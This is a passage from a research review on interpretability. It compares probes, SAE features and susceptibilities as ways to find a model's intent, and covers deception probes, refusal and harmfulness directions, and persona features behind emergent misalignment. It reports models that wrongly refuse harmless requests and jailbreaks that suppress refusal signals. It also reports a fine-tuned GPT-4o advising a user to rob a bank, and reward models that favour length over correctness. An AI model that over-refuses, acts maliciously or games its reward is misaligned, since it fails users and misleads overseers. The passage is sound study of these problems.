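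Features that ranked high on both lists also had a smaller advantage over features that ranked high only for the probe when Tiwari and colleagues chose features on half of the statements and ablated them on the other half. In this stricter test, ablating the first group changed 12.2% of answers, and ablating the second changed 8.5%. All of these results come from one model, one layer and one SAE.

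The experiment shows that the 16 shared features influence whether the model answers "True" or "False", but it is weaker evidence about deception. On 800 statements, ablating the features turned 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 the other way, which Tiwari and colleagues take as a sign of consistent control. But the model had answered "True" 710 times, so far more answers could change in that direction. About 12% of the "True" answers changed, compared with about 4% of the "False" ones. Removing the features also did not make the model honest. It had been right 40% of the time despite the instruction to answer wrongly, and its accuracy fell to 33% after the ablation.

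The list of a probe's important features can be arbitrary. In a further check, Tiwari and colleagues fitted logistic probes with different penalties on the weights, and all of them were at least 98% accurate on the training data. Yet the 30 most important features of the most heavily penalised probe barely overlapped with those of the unpenalised one (Jaccard similarity 0.07).

### Directions that detect and directions that steer

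Sometimes a probe can read information in a model perfectly, but steering can hardly use it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked a small Gemma 2 model about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia. From the fifth layer on, a probe separated invented names from real ones with an AUROC of 1. The model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

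Several attempts to turn this detection into refusals failed:

- Steering along the difference of means between invented and real names made the model fabricate more.
- Amplifying an SAE feature by up to 50 times left refusals unchanged and cost two correct answers to real questions. The feature was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones.
- A direction built from the output weights of cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" did reduce fabrication, but only to about 40%.

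The direction that promotes refusals had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with this last direction and −0.06 with the difference of means. Unrelated directions in a space of this size typically have cosine similarities within about 0.02 of zero.

Rotating the cautious direction by 15 degrees towards the refusal direction worked better. It raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones, such as a fictitious treaty. The model gave one additional wrong answer or refusal on 55 real questions. A weaker intervention avoided that error but raised refusals only to 57% and 33%, respectively.

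Galeone and colleagues found that the angle between the detector and control directions doesn't predict whether steering will work. A Llama model with nearly the same geometry refused every invented name without any steering. Steering worked best for removing the code fences around JSON output, but there the same vector served as detector and control, so the two were automatically perfectly aligned.

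The perfect detector may also rely partly on a surface cue. The size of a name's input vector, before the model has computed anything, was enough to classify 83% of the names correctly. Invented names consist of unusual letter sequences, so the detector could be responding to rarity. Galeone and colleagues object that the detector also separates obscure real places from famous ones, but rarity could explain this too, since obscure names appear less often in text.

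*Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) found a similar division across ten models and 15 tasks, including gender, emotion and language. It compared ways of building a direction from contrasts such as "he" and "she" in the same sentence. One method takes the difference between the activations on the two words. Another uses gradients, which measure how the loss on each word would change if the activation or the model's weights changed slightly.

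Activation gradients gave the best interventions, although activation values gave the best detectors. An intervention's score was the average change in the target's probability when steering towards and away from it, provided that general language modelling got no more than about 1% worse. By this measure, directions from gradients were about twice as effective as those from activation values when each used its best layer. SAE features came last, with an average change of 5 percentage points.

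This is partly because the two versions of a sentence have identical activations until "he" or "she" appears. The difference therefore has to come from the word itself, but steering must act before the model produces that word. Selecting SAE features from the earlier position raised their score, but only to 0.075.

This measure of success has a drawback for studying intent, because most of the targets are particular words and the gradients come from the same word probabilities that determine the score. A direction could therefore score very well by promoting "she" without representing gender. In the example model that refuses on alarming words, the gradient of refusal would point entirely along the second entry, so it would control refusals perfectly without containing any information about the user's aim.

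### Harmfulness and refusal in chat models

Refusal is the best-studied case because it involves both a judgement about the request and an action. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for the judgement and the action in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token before the answer, which is part of the chat format's fixed markers.

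They averaged the model's activations separately for harmful requests it refused and harmless requests it answered, then checked which average its activations resembled when it made mistakes. At the end of the request, activations for harmless XSTest questions that the model wrongly refused resembled those for other harmless requests. Just before the answer, they resembled those for refused requests. Harmful requests that the model accepted showed the reverse pattern. The first position therefore seems to reflect harmfulness and the second the decision to refuse.

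Zhao and colleagues built a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1. The harmfulness direction could make Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and the refusal direction could make it refuse all of them. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models.

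Both directions can cause refusals, so those results cannot show that they do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Steering a harmless request towards harmfulness changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering it towards refusal generally left it at "No". A direction that merely triggered the usual language of refusal would not change the answer to "Certainly". This is good evidence that the model's judgement of harm and its decision to refuse are separate, and that both affect what it writes.

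This result is weaker evidence that the judgement concerns the user's aim. The added question is whether a request could cause harm, and a worried parent's question about household chemicals could. Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions differ between kinds of risk, which would be expected if they partly represent topics. The XSTest result is evidence against simple word-spotting, because its harmless questions contain alarming words but still fall on the harmless side. However, format might explain this, since XSTest consists of questions and harmful requests in standard collections are often commands. XSTest's own harmful questions would be a useful control.

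Zhao and colleagues also used the harmfulness signal as a detector and compared it with Llama Guard 3, a model trained to recognise unsafe text. The table shows how often each correctly classified requests that the chat model had handled wrongly.

| Model | Refused harmless: signal | Refused harmless: Llama Guard | Accepted harmful: signal | Accepted harmful: Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% | 84.4% | 93.9% | 45.5% |
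| Llama 3 8B | 78.5% | 50.0% | 59.3% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 91.6% | 50.0% | 54.6% | 59.4% |

The harmfulness signal was good at identifying harmless requests. But in two of the models, it identified little more than half of the harmful requests that the model accepted, so the average pattern did not hold for many individual requests. It also identified between 42 and 75% of the harmful requests that the model accepted after persuasive rewording. Since rewording changes the language but not the aim, a signal that tracked only the aim should have identified nearly all of them. Some other jailbreaks lowered only the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal largely intact.

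Yeo and colleagues found a similar separation with SAE features in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. One group of features was common to all the kinds of harm they examined and seemed to control refusal directly. Other features were specific to one kind of harm, such as violence or drugs, and acted on the refusal features. Intervening on these harm features suppressed the refusal features at a rate of 0.48 in Gemma and 0.51 in Llama, compared with 0.05 and 0.19 for random features.

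Many of these harm features seem to respond to specific words. Yeo and colleagues note that the features often correspond to the token on which they are active, and Zhao and colleagues describe them as often matching dangerous trigger words. An alarming word would then activate a harm feature, which would activate a refusal feature. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that replacing one word with a harmless synonym can prevent a refusal.

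A feature can be both causal and purely lexical. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that represent a single word. Deleting these features lowered the model's score for that word in 178 of the 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer tested.

Changing refusal features can also damage unrelated abilities. Yeo and colleagues tested the models on school mathematics and science questions while intervening on the features. They reported only minor losses, except for Llama on the science questions, and found Llama more sensitive to interventions in general. Making a model more cautious can also make it almost useless, as with a direction that makes Llama 3 refuse 94% of harmless requests.

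### Persona features

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, makes the strongest case that some SAE features track something broader than words. It studies models that become malicious in general after training on bad behaviour in one narrow area. For example, a version of GPT-4o trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Training on bad medical, legal or financial advice also made models broadly malicious, as did training on insecure code, to a lesser degree.

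To find the cause, Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million features and compared feature activations before and after the harmful training, using 44 test prompts. They took the 1,000 features whose activations had risen most and steered the model with each. Ten of them had the strongest effect on misalignment, which here means malicious intent or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. For each feature, they limited the strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.

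A "toxic persona" feature was the most effective. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the models with harmful training. Its activation also separated every misaligned model examined from every aligned one. This separation is slightly less impressive than it sounds, because the features had been ranked by how much their activation rose in nine of the misaligned models.

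A later test is more convincing. When only 5% of the training examples were insecure code or subtly wrong health advice, the feature became substantially more active, although the model's misalignment score was still 0%. Larger shares of bad data produced misaligned answers. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, and that model scored 0% on the same evaluation.

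The vocabulary of the training data is unlikely to explain this result. Subtly wrong health advice sounds much like good advice, and neither resembles insecure code or the speech of a villain. The topic cannot explain it either, because the comparison models were trained on correct answers in the same areas. The feature also cannot have been reacting only to openly malicious answers, because it rose before the evaluation found any.

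The feature could still partly represent wording. The words that its decoder direction promotes most include "killing", "assault" and "executions". The texts that activate it most are usually toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and steering with it produces answers in the style of a comically evil character. Wang and colleagues observe that the individual tokens on which such features are active don't obviously relate to the concept, and that the features often stay active over long stretches of text. This is evidence against the features being word detectors, but they could still be tracking tone or literary genre, which also last for many sentences.

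The other nine features support the same interpretation. Several represent sarcasm or satire, and one represents scathing reviews. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with a satire feature did cause factual errors. The model therefore seems to have several styles of character, each with its own behaviour, rather than a single mechanism for bad intentions. These results don't show that the behaviour adapts to what the audience believes, so playing such a character would not yet count as strategic deception by the standard of Smith and colleagues.

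A matched test could show whether the feature tracks a malicious disposition or only the language associated with one. If it tracks the disposition, it should be active when a model gives dangerous advice in a calm, polite voice, and inactive when the model quotes a villain in a book review. The subtly wrong health advice is close to the first case, and the feature was active there.

In *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a December 2025 follow-up from OpenAI, Tom Dupré la Tour examined the features whose activations fell most after the harmful training. The feature with the largest drop seems to represent the helpful assistant, and steering towards it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models. Many of the features that restored good behaviour did little to misalign the original model when steered the other way, so they appear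 to protect against misalignment without being its main cause.

The assistant feature has an obvious surface cue, the marker that opens every assistant message. The feature is most active on that marker, and no other feature is as active there. Steering with it on every token may therefore act as a constant signal that the assistant is speaking. OpenAI offers some evidence for a broader meaning. The feature is also active on many tokens within the assistant's messages and on explanatory web pages, and it is more active when the model answers a question as the assistant than when it answers the same question as a user. But that last comparison also changes the role marker, so it doesn't separate the persona from the format.

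### The dispute over steering with SAE features

Wang and colleagues write that SAEs helped them make progress faster than simpler methods had. Results from steering benchmarks are more mixed. In AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, a model is given an instruction to follow while being steered towards a concept such as baseball. Another language model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 gives 0. AxBench concludes that even simple baselines outperform SAEs.

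In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that the features were badly chosen. They matched SAE features to the tags users gave their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the best matches. On several of the sites, steering Gemma 2 9B with these features roughly matched AxBench's results for LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights. That was far better than AxBench had reported for SAEs, but worse than asking for the concept in the prompt.

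Some of the improvement comes from the test conditions. Jørgensen and Hansen chose the best strength for each feature, while AxBench used one strength for all features. Their tags were also simpler than AxBench's automatic descriptions, and scores for prompting rose as well. They found that the gap between steering and prompting had mostly closed on the part of the rating that depends on the concept, so better selection probably explains much of the gain. They still describe steering as controlled damage to a model and consider it more useful for research than for products.

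By contrast, SAE features scored low in Drechsel and Herbold, and the feature for invented names had no effect on refusals. Effects can also depend on which SAE a researcher uses. When Cho and colleagues deleted a word's feature using SAEs from LlamaScope, a public collection, the word returned to within a factor of two of its previous rank in 96 to 98% of cases. With two other collections, the damage lasted. Steering strengths do not carry over between models either. Galeone and colleagues needed a strength of 15 for a small Gemma model, 5 for Qwen and 1 for Llama, while a larger Gemma model resisted the same intervention. When they steered too hard, the small Gemma model repeated "Paris".

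Random directions are an essential control. Any large disturbance can change what a model does, so comparing an intervention only with no intervention may overstate how much the chosen direction or feature matters. None of the 100 random directions that Galeone and colleagues tried affected the code fences, and random features changed only about 1% of the answers in the truth experiment. But in the Llama model that Yeo and colleagues studied, the suppression rate for random features was more than a third of the rate for harm features.

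The two sides may also disagree because they steer different things. Jørgensen and Hansen were surprised that features selected only for predicting a tag could steer so well. This makes sense for topics, because a text about baseball usually continues with more baseball, so the same feature can both recognise the topic and help write about it. A harmful request is usually followed by a refusal or an answer, so recognising the user's aim and acting on it require different outputs. Success at steering topics is therefore weak evidence that the same method would find an intent. A feature that fills an answer with baseball vocabulary would also score well on AxBench.

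## What susceptibilities group together in trained models

Susceptibilities allow a more open-ended search than steering, which requires choosing a direction first. Researchers can estimate susceptibilities for thousands of tokens without labels and see which tokens affect the model in similar ways. In language models, the groups that researchers have described mostly reflect grammar, punctuation and format. These groups depend on more than a token's identity, but they don't correspond to a user's or the model's aim.

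### The induction circuit in a small transformer

Baker and colleagues tried the method on a model that earlier researchers had partly explained. It has 3 million weights and two layers with eight attention heads each, and it learned to predict text from the Pile. Five of its heads form an induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. For example, if "Prior Art" appeared earlier in a document, the circuit makes the model more likely to predict "Art" the next time "Prior" appears.

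Baker and colleagues estimated susceptibilities for 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets and looked for the main directions of variation in each layer. The first principal component is the nearly uniform response described earlier. It has spaces and the beginnings of words at one end, and word endings and closing brackets at the other. The researchers think it reflects how the model divides text into words.

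The second component separates the induction circuit from the rest of the model. All five circuit heads have positive weights in it, and the other eleven heads have negative weights. Each layer has eight heads, which can be split into two groups in 127 ways, so if every split were equally likely, the chance of getting the right split in both layers would be about 1 in 16,000. The circuit also appeared in this component in all four training runs examined.

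In the data, this component contrasts word endings with repeated sequences. Baker and colleagues counted a sequence as induction only if its second token follows its first at most 5% of the time in general. This rule excludes common pairs such as "of the", which a model can predict without relying on an earlier occurrence.

The second component explains only 1.8% of the variance in the lower layer and 0.4% in the upper one, although that is about 40 to 45% of the variance the first component leaves unexplained. Baker and colleagues could recognise the circuit because they already knew which heads belonged to it. In an unfamiliar model, a component this small would be easy to overlook or misread. The third component was harder to interpret, even in this model. Three of its five positively weighted heads were known to help with closing brackets, but the role of at least one other was unclear.

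Some of the variation may also come from a token's position. Baker and colleagues found that susceptibilities tend to rise with context length, especially for some heads in the upper layer. They take this as a sign that susceptibilities depend on the context as well as on the token. Two tokens could therefore have similar vectors partly because both come late in a text.

### From 780,000 tokens to 510 clusters

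Gordon and colleagues (ICML 2026) moved on to the smallest Pythia model, which has 14 million weights. Their 780,000 susceptibility vectors come from 60,000 tokens in each of 13 parts of the Pile, including code, scientific papers, court documents, emails and math problems.

The clustering method linked each token to the 45 tokens with the nearest vectors, giving closer pairs stronger links. It then searched for groups with low conductance, which is the share of the members' total link strength that leads outside the group. For example, if the members' links have a total strength of 100 and 20 of that leads outside the group, the conductance is 0.2.

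The search starts at a random token and ranks the others by how often a random walk that keeps jumping back to the start would visit them. It cuts this list at the point where the group above the cut has the lowest conductance. It rejects groups of fewer than 20 tokens and groups that contain nearly every token the walk reached. The latter occur in the dense middle of the data, where there is no natural boundary. The search then sets aside the tokens it has processed and starts again from another token.

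This produced 510 clusters with an average of 976 tokens each. If no token belongs to two clusters, more than a third of the 780,000 tokens fall outside them. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the cluster labels and the researchers reviewed them. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that described over 90% of their members well.

The Gaussian noise control, which alters the weights without using the loss, gave only 288 clusters, averaging 567 tokens each. It also had no cluster for the "<" that opens an HTML tag, while the local posterior put opening and closing tags in separate regions. The clusters therefore depend on the shape of the loss around the trained weights, as the earlier comparison of quotation marks suggested.

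### One token in several roles, several tokens in one role

Gordon and colleagues found that susceptibilities reflect more than a token's identity: occurrences of the same token, such as an asterisk, often belong to different clusters when they serve different purposes.

| Token | One cluster | Another cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Asterisk | multiplication in algebra | emphasis in Markdown, a simple formatting language |
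| Full stop | decimal point | end of a statement |
| Opening bracket | before a function's argument | before an option in a list, as in "(a)" |
| Dollar sign | start of a formula in LaTeX, a typesetting language | end of a formula |
| "00" | minutes in a time of day | part of a hexadecimal number |

Different tokens can also share a cluster. One cluster contains the letters h, u, y, o and w when they are variables after a multiplication sign. Others contain "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject, or prepositions after passive verbs. A few clusters group tokens by meaning more than by grammar, such as one for months and seasons and one for "people" and other plural nouns for groups.

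These examples rule out sorting by token alone, but a nearby token may still act as a surface cue. An asterisk that follows "3" is probably a multiplication sign, so the previous token alone could separate many mathematical asterisks from those in Markdown. The variables in the mixed cluster all follow an asterisk, and the digits in another cluster all follow an exponent sign, so these clusters could reflect the preceding symbol as easily as the mathematical role. The cluster of "will" and "must" is better evidence of a grammatical role, because many different nouns and pronouns can come before these verbs.

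The Gaussian noise control tests whether the loss matters, but not whether the neighbouring token would be enough to produce the clusters. A text-only baseline would be more informative, as it was for probes. Researchers could group the texts by their last two tokens and check how many of the 510 clusters these groups reproduce.

The clusters are also less varied than the examples of shared roles might suggest. Gordon and colleagues measured the entropy of the tokens in each cluster, which is zero when all the tokens are the same and rises with variety. The average was 1.23, compared with 0.94 for the noise control. An entropy of 1.23 is equivalent to about 2.3 equally common tokens if the unit is bits, or 3.4 if it is nats. A few tokens therefore dominate a typical cluster, and some clusters contain only one token, such as "will", in many different contexts.

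One cluster contains the answers "True" and "False" on a new line after mathematics problems. The two tokens have the same role in the format but opposite meanings. Membership in the cluster therefore shows that a token is an answer, but not which answer it is or whether it is correct. The mode decomposition explained earlier allows for this, because opposite continuations can have identical diagonal propensities.

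### Matching clusters with SAE features

Gordon and colleagues also checked whether SAEs find the same patterns. This is the nearest thing to a direct comparison between susceptibilities and SAE features, but the two come from different models. No trained SAEs were available for the 14-million-weight model, so the researchers used SAEs for three middle layers of the 70-million-weight Pythia model, with 32,768 features per layer.

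For each cluster, they sampled up to 30 tokens and ran the larger model on a window of about 60 tokens around each one. A feature counted as active on a sampled token if its activation there was at least 0.1 and in roughly the top tenth of its activations in that window. A feature matched the cluster if it was active on at least 80% of the sampled tokens (24 out of 30, for example). By this rule, 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%) had a match.

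To check that the matching features were specific, the researchers measured how often each was active on tokens from 20 other randomly chosen clusters. Almost all the rates were below 5%. For example, one cluster consists of opening brackets after function names in algebra problems. Its matching feature was active on 93.3% of the tokens sampled from that cluster and 4.3% of the tokens from other clusters.

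Matches this strong are very unlikely to arise by chance, but the comparison does not show that the feature and the cluster track the same role. A feature that is active on every opening bracket, regardless of its role, would match the cluster of function brackets perfectly. If one of the 20 random clusters also consisted of opening brackets, the feature's average rate across those 20 would still be only 5%. A harder test would compare function brackets with the brackets in multiple-choice lists, where the token is the same and only the role differs.

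The match rate does not measure how much structure the two methods share, and Gordon and colleagues warn against overinterpreting it. Several SAE features are usually active on the same token, while their method puts each token in only one cluster. A token that follows two patterns may therefore be in a cluster for one of them and activate a feature for the other. The difference in models could also hide some matches. Gordon and colleagues do not claim that clusters and features correspond one to one.

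Even a perfect match rate would be weak evidence about intent, because both methods could pick up the same surface cues. Heap and colleagues found that SAEs trained on Pythia models with random weights mostly have features for one or a few tokens, and such features might match many of the clusters. Repeating the comparison with those SAEs would show how many of the 259 matches depend on the model having been trained.

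### What happens in larger models

Gordon and colleagues tested whether the clusters were specific to a tiny model by computing susceptibilities for the same tokens in five larger Pythia models. They kept the original 510 clusters and remeasured their conductance using each larger model's links between tokens. A random set of tokens has a conductance close to 1, since nearly all of its members' neighbours are outside the set. The clusters had significantly lower conductance in every model, including the largest, which has 1.4 billion weights, so their members tend to stay close together.

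This shows that the patterns persist, but a random set is an easy standard to beat. The set of all commas in the data might also beat it if being a comma has any effect on a token's susceptibilities. Random sets of the same tokens would be a better comparison for clusters that supposedly depend on role.

The researchers then ran the cluster search from scratch on each model.

| Pythia model | Components | Clusters found |
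|---|---|---|
| 14M | 32 | 510 |
| 31M | 56 | 358 |
| 70M | 56 | 254 |
| 160M | 158 | 311 |
| 410M | 410 | 241 |
| 1.4B | 410 | 249 |

The larger models gave about 50% to 70% as many clusters as the original 510. Almost all had a recognisable theme, but most matched patterns already found among the 510. Larger models predict text better, so it would be surprising if they responded to fewer patterns. Gordon and colleagues suggest that fewer clusters were found because sampling is harder in models with more weights and distances between vectors are noisier when the vectors have more entries. They used 400 samples for every model, whether its vectors had 32 entries or 410.

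They also suggest that a larger model may respond to so many patterns that the boundaries between clusters blur. If so, a method that lets each token belong to several patterns might work better, and they propose training something like an SAE on the susceptibility vectors. For now, there is no sign that clusters become more abstract as models grow. The larger runs used up to 40 GPUs at once for as long as five days. *Patterning in Practice* applies susceptibilities to a reward model with 9 billion parameters, but uses them to change its training data rather than to cluster tokens.

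### Why these clusters reveal little about intent

Some of the 510 clusters form sequences. HTML has clusters for the opening bracket of a tag, the tag's name, its attributes and the closing tag. Code has clusters for the start of a block and for different depths of indentation. Gordon and colleagues observe that the form of the tags and code blocks seems to account for these clusters more than their content does.

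Multiple-choice questions have a similar sequence of clusters, for the brackets around each option, the letters "a" and "b", and the double space between options. An auditor checking whether a model recognises a test could easily mistake these clusters for evidence of evaluation awareness. Nayan and colleagues had the same problem with SAE features that responded to a prompt's format.

However, intent was unlikely to show up in this data. The Pythia models are not chat assistants, and none of the 13 parts of the Pile consists of conversations with one. The people who wrote the texts had aims, but those aims may have little effect on whether the next token is a comma. The absence of clusters for harmful requests is therefore only weak evidence that susceptibilities could not reveal them in a chat model.

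A fairer test would use a chat model and the four kinds of request from the earlier table, harmful and harmless, each with and without an alarming word. Researchers could start the answer to every request with the same word and estimate that word's susceptibility vector for each request. If the vectors grouped by intent, with or without the alarming word, susceptibilities would have separated the user's intent from that cue. If they grouped by the presence of the alarming word, the method would have the same weakness as many probes.

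### Machines whose workings are known

Interpreting a cluster in a language model involves guesswork, because nobody knows exactly how the model makes its predictions. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by studying simple machines whose complete rules can be inspected. Each machine reads a string one symbol at a time and moves between a few internal states until it accepts or rejects the string. Each string is made only of A and B or only of 0 and 1, and the task is to accept those that contain an A or a 0.

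Of the roughly 30.5 billion machines of the size Snikkers and colleagues considered, nearly 19 million gave the right answer on all 28 test strings. The researchers counted machines as the same if they differed only in rules that no test string uses, which left 38,019. These all give the same answers on the test, so any difference in their susceptibilities must come from how they reach those answers.

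One such difference is path separation, which means that the strings a machine accepts never pass through the same intermediate states as the strings it rejects. To estimate susceptibilities, the researchers made each machine's rules slightly random, which turned the rules into probabilities that can vary like weights. They then estimated how 15 rules in each machine responded to each of the 28 strings.

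They proved that path separation leaves a trace in this table of responses. If accepted strings never use a certain state, changing a rule for that state alone cannot affect the loss on those strings. The covariance formula then gives an entry of the form

*a + b·c*,

where *a* and *b* depend only on the rule and *c* depends only on the string. However many strings and rules there are, a table with entries of this form has a rank of at most 2, which means that every row is a combination of the same two patterns. The theorem covers the part of the table for accepted strings and states on the rejecting side, and also the part for rejected strings and states on the accepting side.

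The estimates agreed with the theorem for every path-separated machine. Every machine without path separation had a higher rank, with no exceptions among the 38,019, although nobody has proved that this must be so. Sampling noise can inflate a rank, so Snikkers and colleagues checked how strong the third pattern was in the tables whose rank exceeded the limit. Its median strength was about half that of the first pattern, far too large to be noise.

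They also looked at machines that treat A like 0 and B like 1. Swapping the symbols leaves the rules of such a machine unchanged, so the table of responses should show the same symmetry. They measured departures from this symmetry on a scale from 0 to 1. In one version of the experiment, the median was 0.015 for machines with the symmetry and 0.183 for the others.

These results show that susceptibilities can reveal differences in mechanism that don't appear in the machine's answers on the test. But this depended on a theorem about which part of the table to examine, and nobody has a comparable theorem for harmful intent. In the cluster analysis, the main direction of variation was strongly correlated with both path separation (−0.97) and the average time a machine took to finish (0.84), so it would be hard to tell a difference in method from a difference in speed using that direction alone.

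Explaining the finer clusters took trial and error, even though every rule could be inspected. The clusters also changed with the inverse temperature. Some appeared at values between 1 and 30, and others only at 1,000. A language model's clusters may also depend on this setting, and checking what they mean is much harder.

### An agent that learns the corner before the cheese

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, studied an agent that learns to move a mouse around an 11 × 11 grid and is rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese. In their main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of the training games and in a random place in the rest. The designers want the agent to track the cheese's location, and the corner is a surface cue for it.

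Training usually goes through three phases. At first the mouse moves up or left at random. Then it heads for the corner, passing through the cheese if the cheese lies on a shortest path. Finally it goes to the cheese, wherever that is. Elliott and colleagues replaced the loss with regret, which is how far the mouse's reward falls short of the best possible, and estimated how six parts of the network would respond if each starting position became more common.

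In the first phase, the agent acts the same way in every position, but the susceptibilities already differ between positions to the right of or below the cheese and all other positions. The researchers see this as a sign that the network latently encodes some of the geometry. A simpler explanation is that moving up and left can reach the cheese only from positions to the right of or below it, so small weight changes affect the reward more there.

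Two small groups of positions stood out from similar ones in the first phase, and this finer pattern is harder to dismiss. In one group, the cheese is just to the right of the corner and the mouse is in the left column. In the other, the cheese is just below the corner and the mouse is in the top row. In both, the mouse ends up in the corner, one step from the cheese. These are conflict cases because the corner and the cheese require different moves.

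When Elliott and colleagues removed these positions from training, only 67 of 100 agents reached the final phase, compared with 89 of 100 when they removed other positions that had not stood out, and 96 of 105 when they removed nothing. The difference between 67 and 89 is unlikely to be due to chance. The susceptibilities had therefore singled out training examples that help the agent stop relying on the corner, and they did so before its behaviour showed any difference between these positions and others.

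Early in the final phase, the agent finds the cheese from every position, but the susceptibilities form two groups, one for positions from which heading for the corner had already worked and one for positions that required something new. Elliott and colleagues suggest that the network still handles the first group with a simpler routine left over from the second phase. As training continues, the two groups start to merge and the susceptibilities shrink to about a seventh of their size, though the agent's behaviour barely changes.

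If this interpretation is right, susceptibilities can detect traces of an earlier reliance on a cue after the behaviour has become correct. Steering experiments gave some independent support, because the agent was, on average, harder to steer away from the directions that the susceptibilities identified. This is closer to a test of what a model is trying to do than the Pythia clusters are, although the agent has one simple task and the researchers already knew that the corner was the relevant cue.

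A further experiment shows that a group need not correspond to anything in the data. When the cheese was equally likely to be anywhere, no direction was special in the training games. Yet in 79% of 101 training runs, the susceptibilities singled out positions in one or two directions from the cheese, such as directly to its right. The directions varied between runs and seemed to depend mainly on the network's random starting weights. A researcher who studied only one trained model could therefore mistake an accidental group for a meaningful category.

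### Predicting a response and judging similarity

Clustering assumes that tokens with similar vectors matter to the model in similar ways. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026), a related study of whole networks, gives a reason for caution. Truong treats two partly trained networks as being in the same state if they respond alike when someone disturbs their training and then lets it continue.

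The networks were small transformers learning addition with remainders. Truong tripled the weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, for 200 steps and then measured the effect on the test loss. Repeating the experiment from the same saved network gave similar results. After 500 steps, differences between saved networks accounted for 93% of the relevant variation, and differences between repetitions accounted for the rest. After 2,000 steps, the saved networks' share had fallen to 53% because random differences between repetitions had accumulated.

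Truong then tried to predict the response from 15 measurements of each network's weights, activations and gradients. Within a training run, these measurements helped predict the response, even after accounting for the network's loss and the size of its weights. Truong next tried to match each network with one from another run that would respond in the same way. Adding the measurements improved the matches by 16%, but in 30% of control trials, shuffling their extra information between runs did at least as well. The test could have missed a weak effect, since it reliably detected only signals about eight times stronger than the one in the real measurements.

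The study's 15 measurements failed as a measure of similarity, but the network's response was highly reproducible over short periods. These results do not show that a network's response is a bad criterion, and the study did not test susceptibilities. Truong does point out that researchers working on susceptibilities have not examined whether the response is reproducible in this sense. Repeated sampling can show how stable susceptibility estimates are, but testing whether the predicted response occurs requires further training.

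Truong's distinction between predicting something and measuring similarity also applies to clusters. Suppose a susceptibility vector has 32 entries. One is +1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, and the other 31 vary independently with variance 1 for reasons unrelated to the user's aim. The average squared distance between two requests is 62 if their aims match and 66 if they differ, but individual squared distances typically vary from these averages by about 16. Clusters would hardly reflect the aim, but a linear probe on the same vectors could identify it perfectly from the one entry. Researchers who find no cluster for an intent should also train a classifier on labelled susceptibility vectors and test it on conflict cases, as they would any other probe.

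## Training-data experiments against style bias and unwanted traits

Susceptibilities predict what would happen if the training data changed, so the most direct way to test them is to change the data and retrain. Researchers have done this with reward models, whose scores should reflect correctness or quality (the intent) rather than length and formatting (the surface cues).

### What RM-Bench measures

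Reward models usually learn from preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a chosen answer that a judge preferred, and a rejected answer. If the chosen answer scores *a* and the rejected one scores *b*, the model assigns the judge's choice a probability of 1/(1 + exp(*b* − *a*)), and the loss is −log of that probability. In the earlier example about Schrödinger's cat, the correct sentence scored 4.48 and the longer wrong one 4.66, which gives the correct one a probability of 46%. The loss falls whenever *a* − *b* increases, whether the model is responding to correctness or only to length.

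RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts on chat, code, mathematics and safety. Liu and colleagues generally used GPT-4o for both the correct and the incorrect answers, so that a reward model could not succeed by recognising the style of a stronger model. They checked code with automatic tests, mathematics against known solutions, and chat answers by hand. In 157 of the safety prompts, the question is harmless but uses alarming wording, and the incorrect answer is a refusal.

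With each answer in three styles, every prompt gives nine comparisons:

| | Incorrect, short | Incorrect, detailed | Incorrect, detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct, short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct, detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct, detailed and formatted** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The Hard comparisons are the conflict cases, so the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy measures the influence of style. This measure is imperfect because the short versions are summaries, which could leave out information that helps show which answer is right. In chat, the summaries average 40 tokens, while the detailed correct answers average 351.

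### From benchmark losses to training weights

For *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 preference pairs from the public Skywork collection. It was right on 87.6% of RM-Bench's Easy comparisons but only 42.4% of its Hard ones. They then sampled 400 slightly altered versions of the model's weights and recorded the loss on each RM-Bench split and each training pair. The covariance between a split's loss and a pair's loss gave the susceptibility for that combination. A positive value means giving the pair more weight in training should raise the loss on that split.

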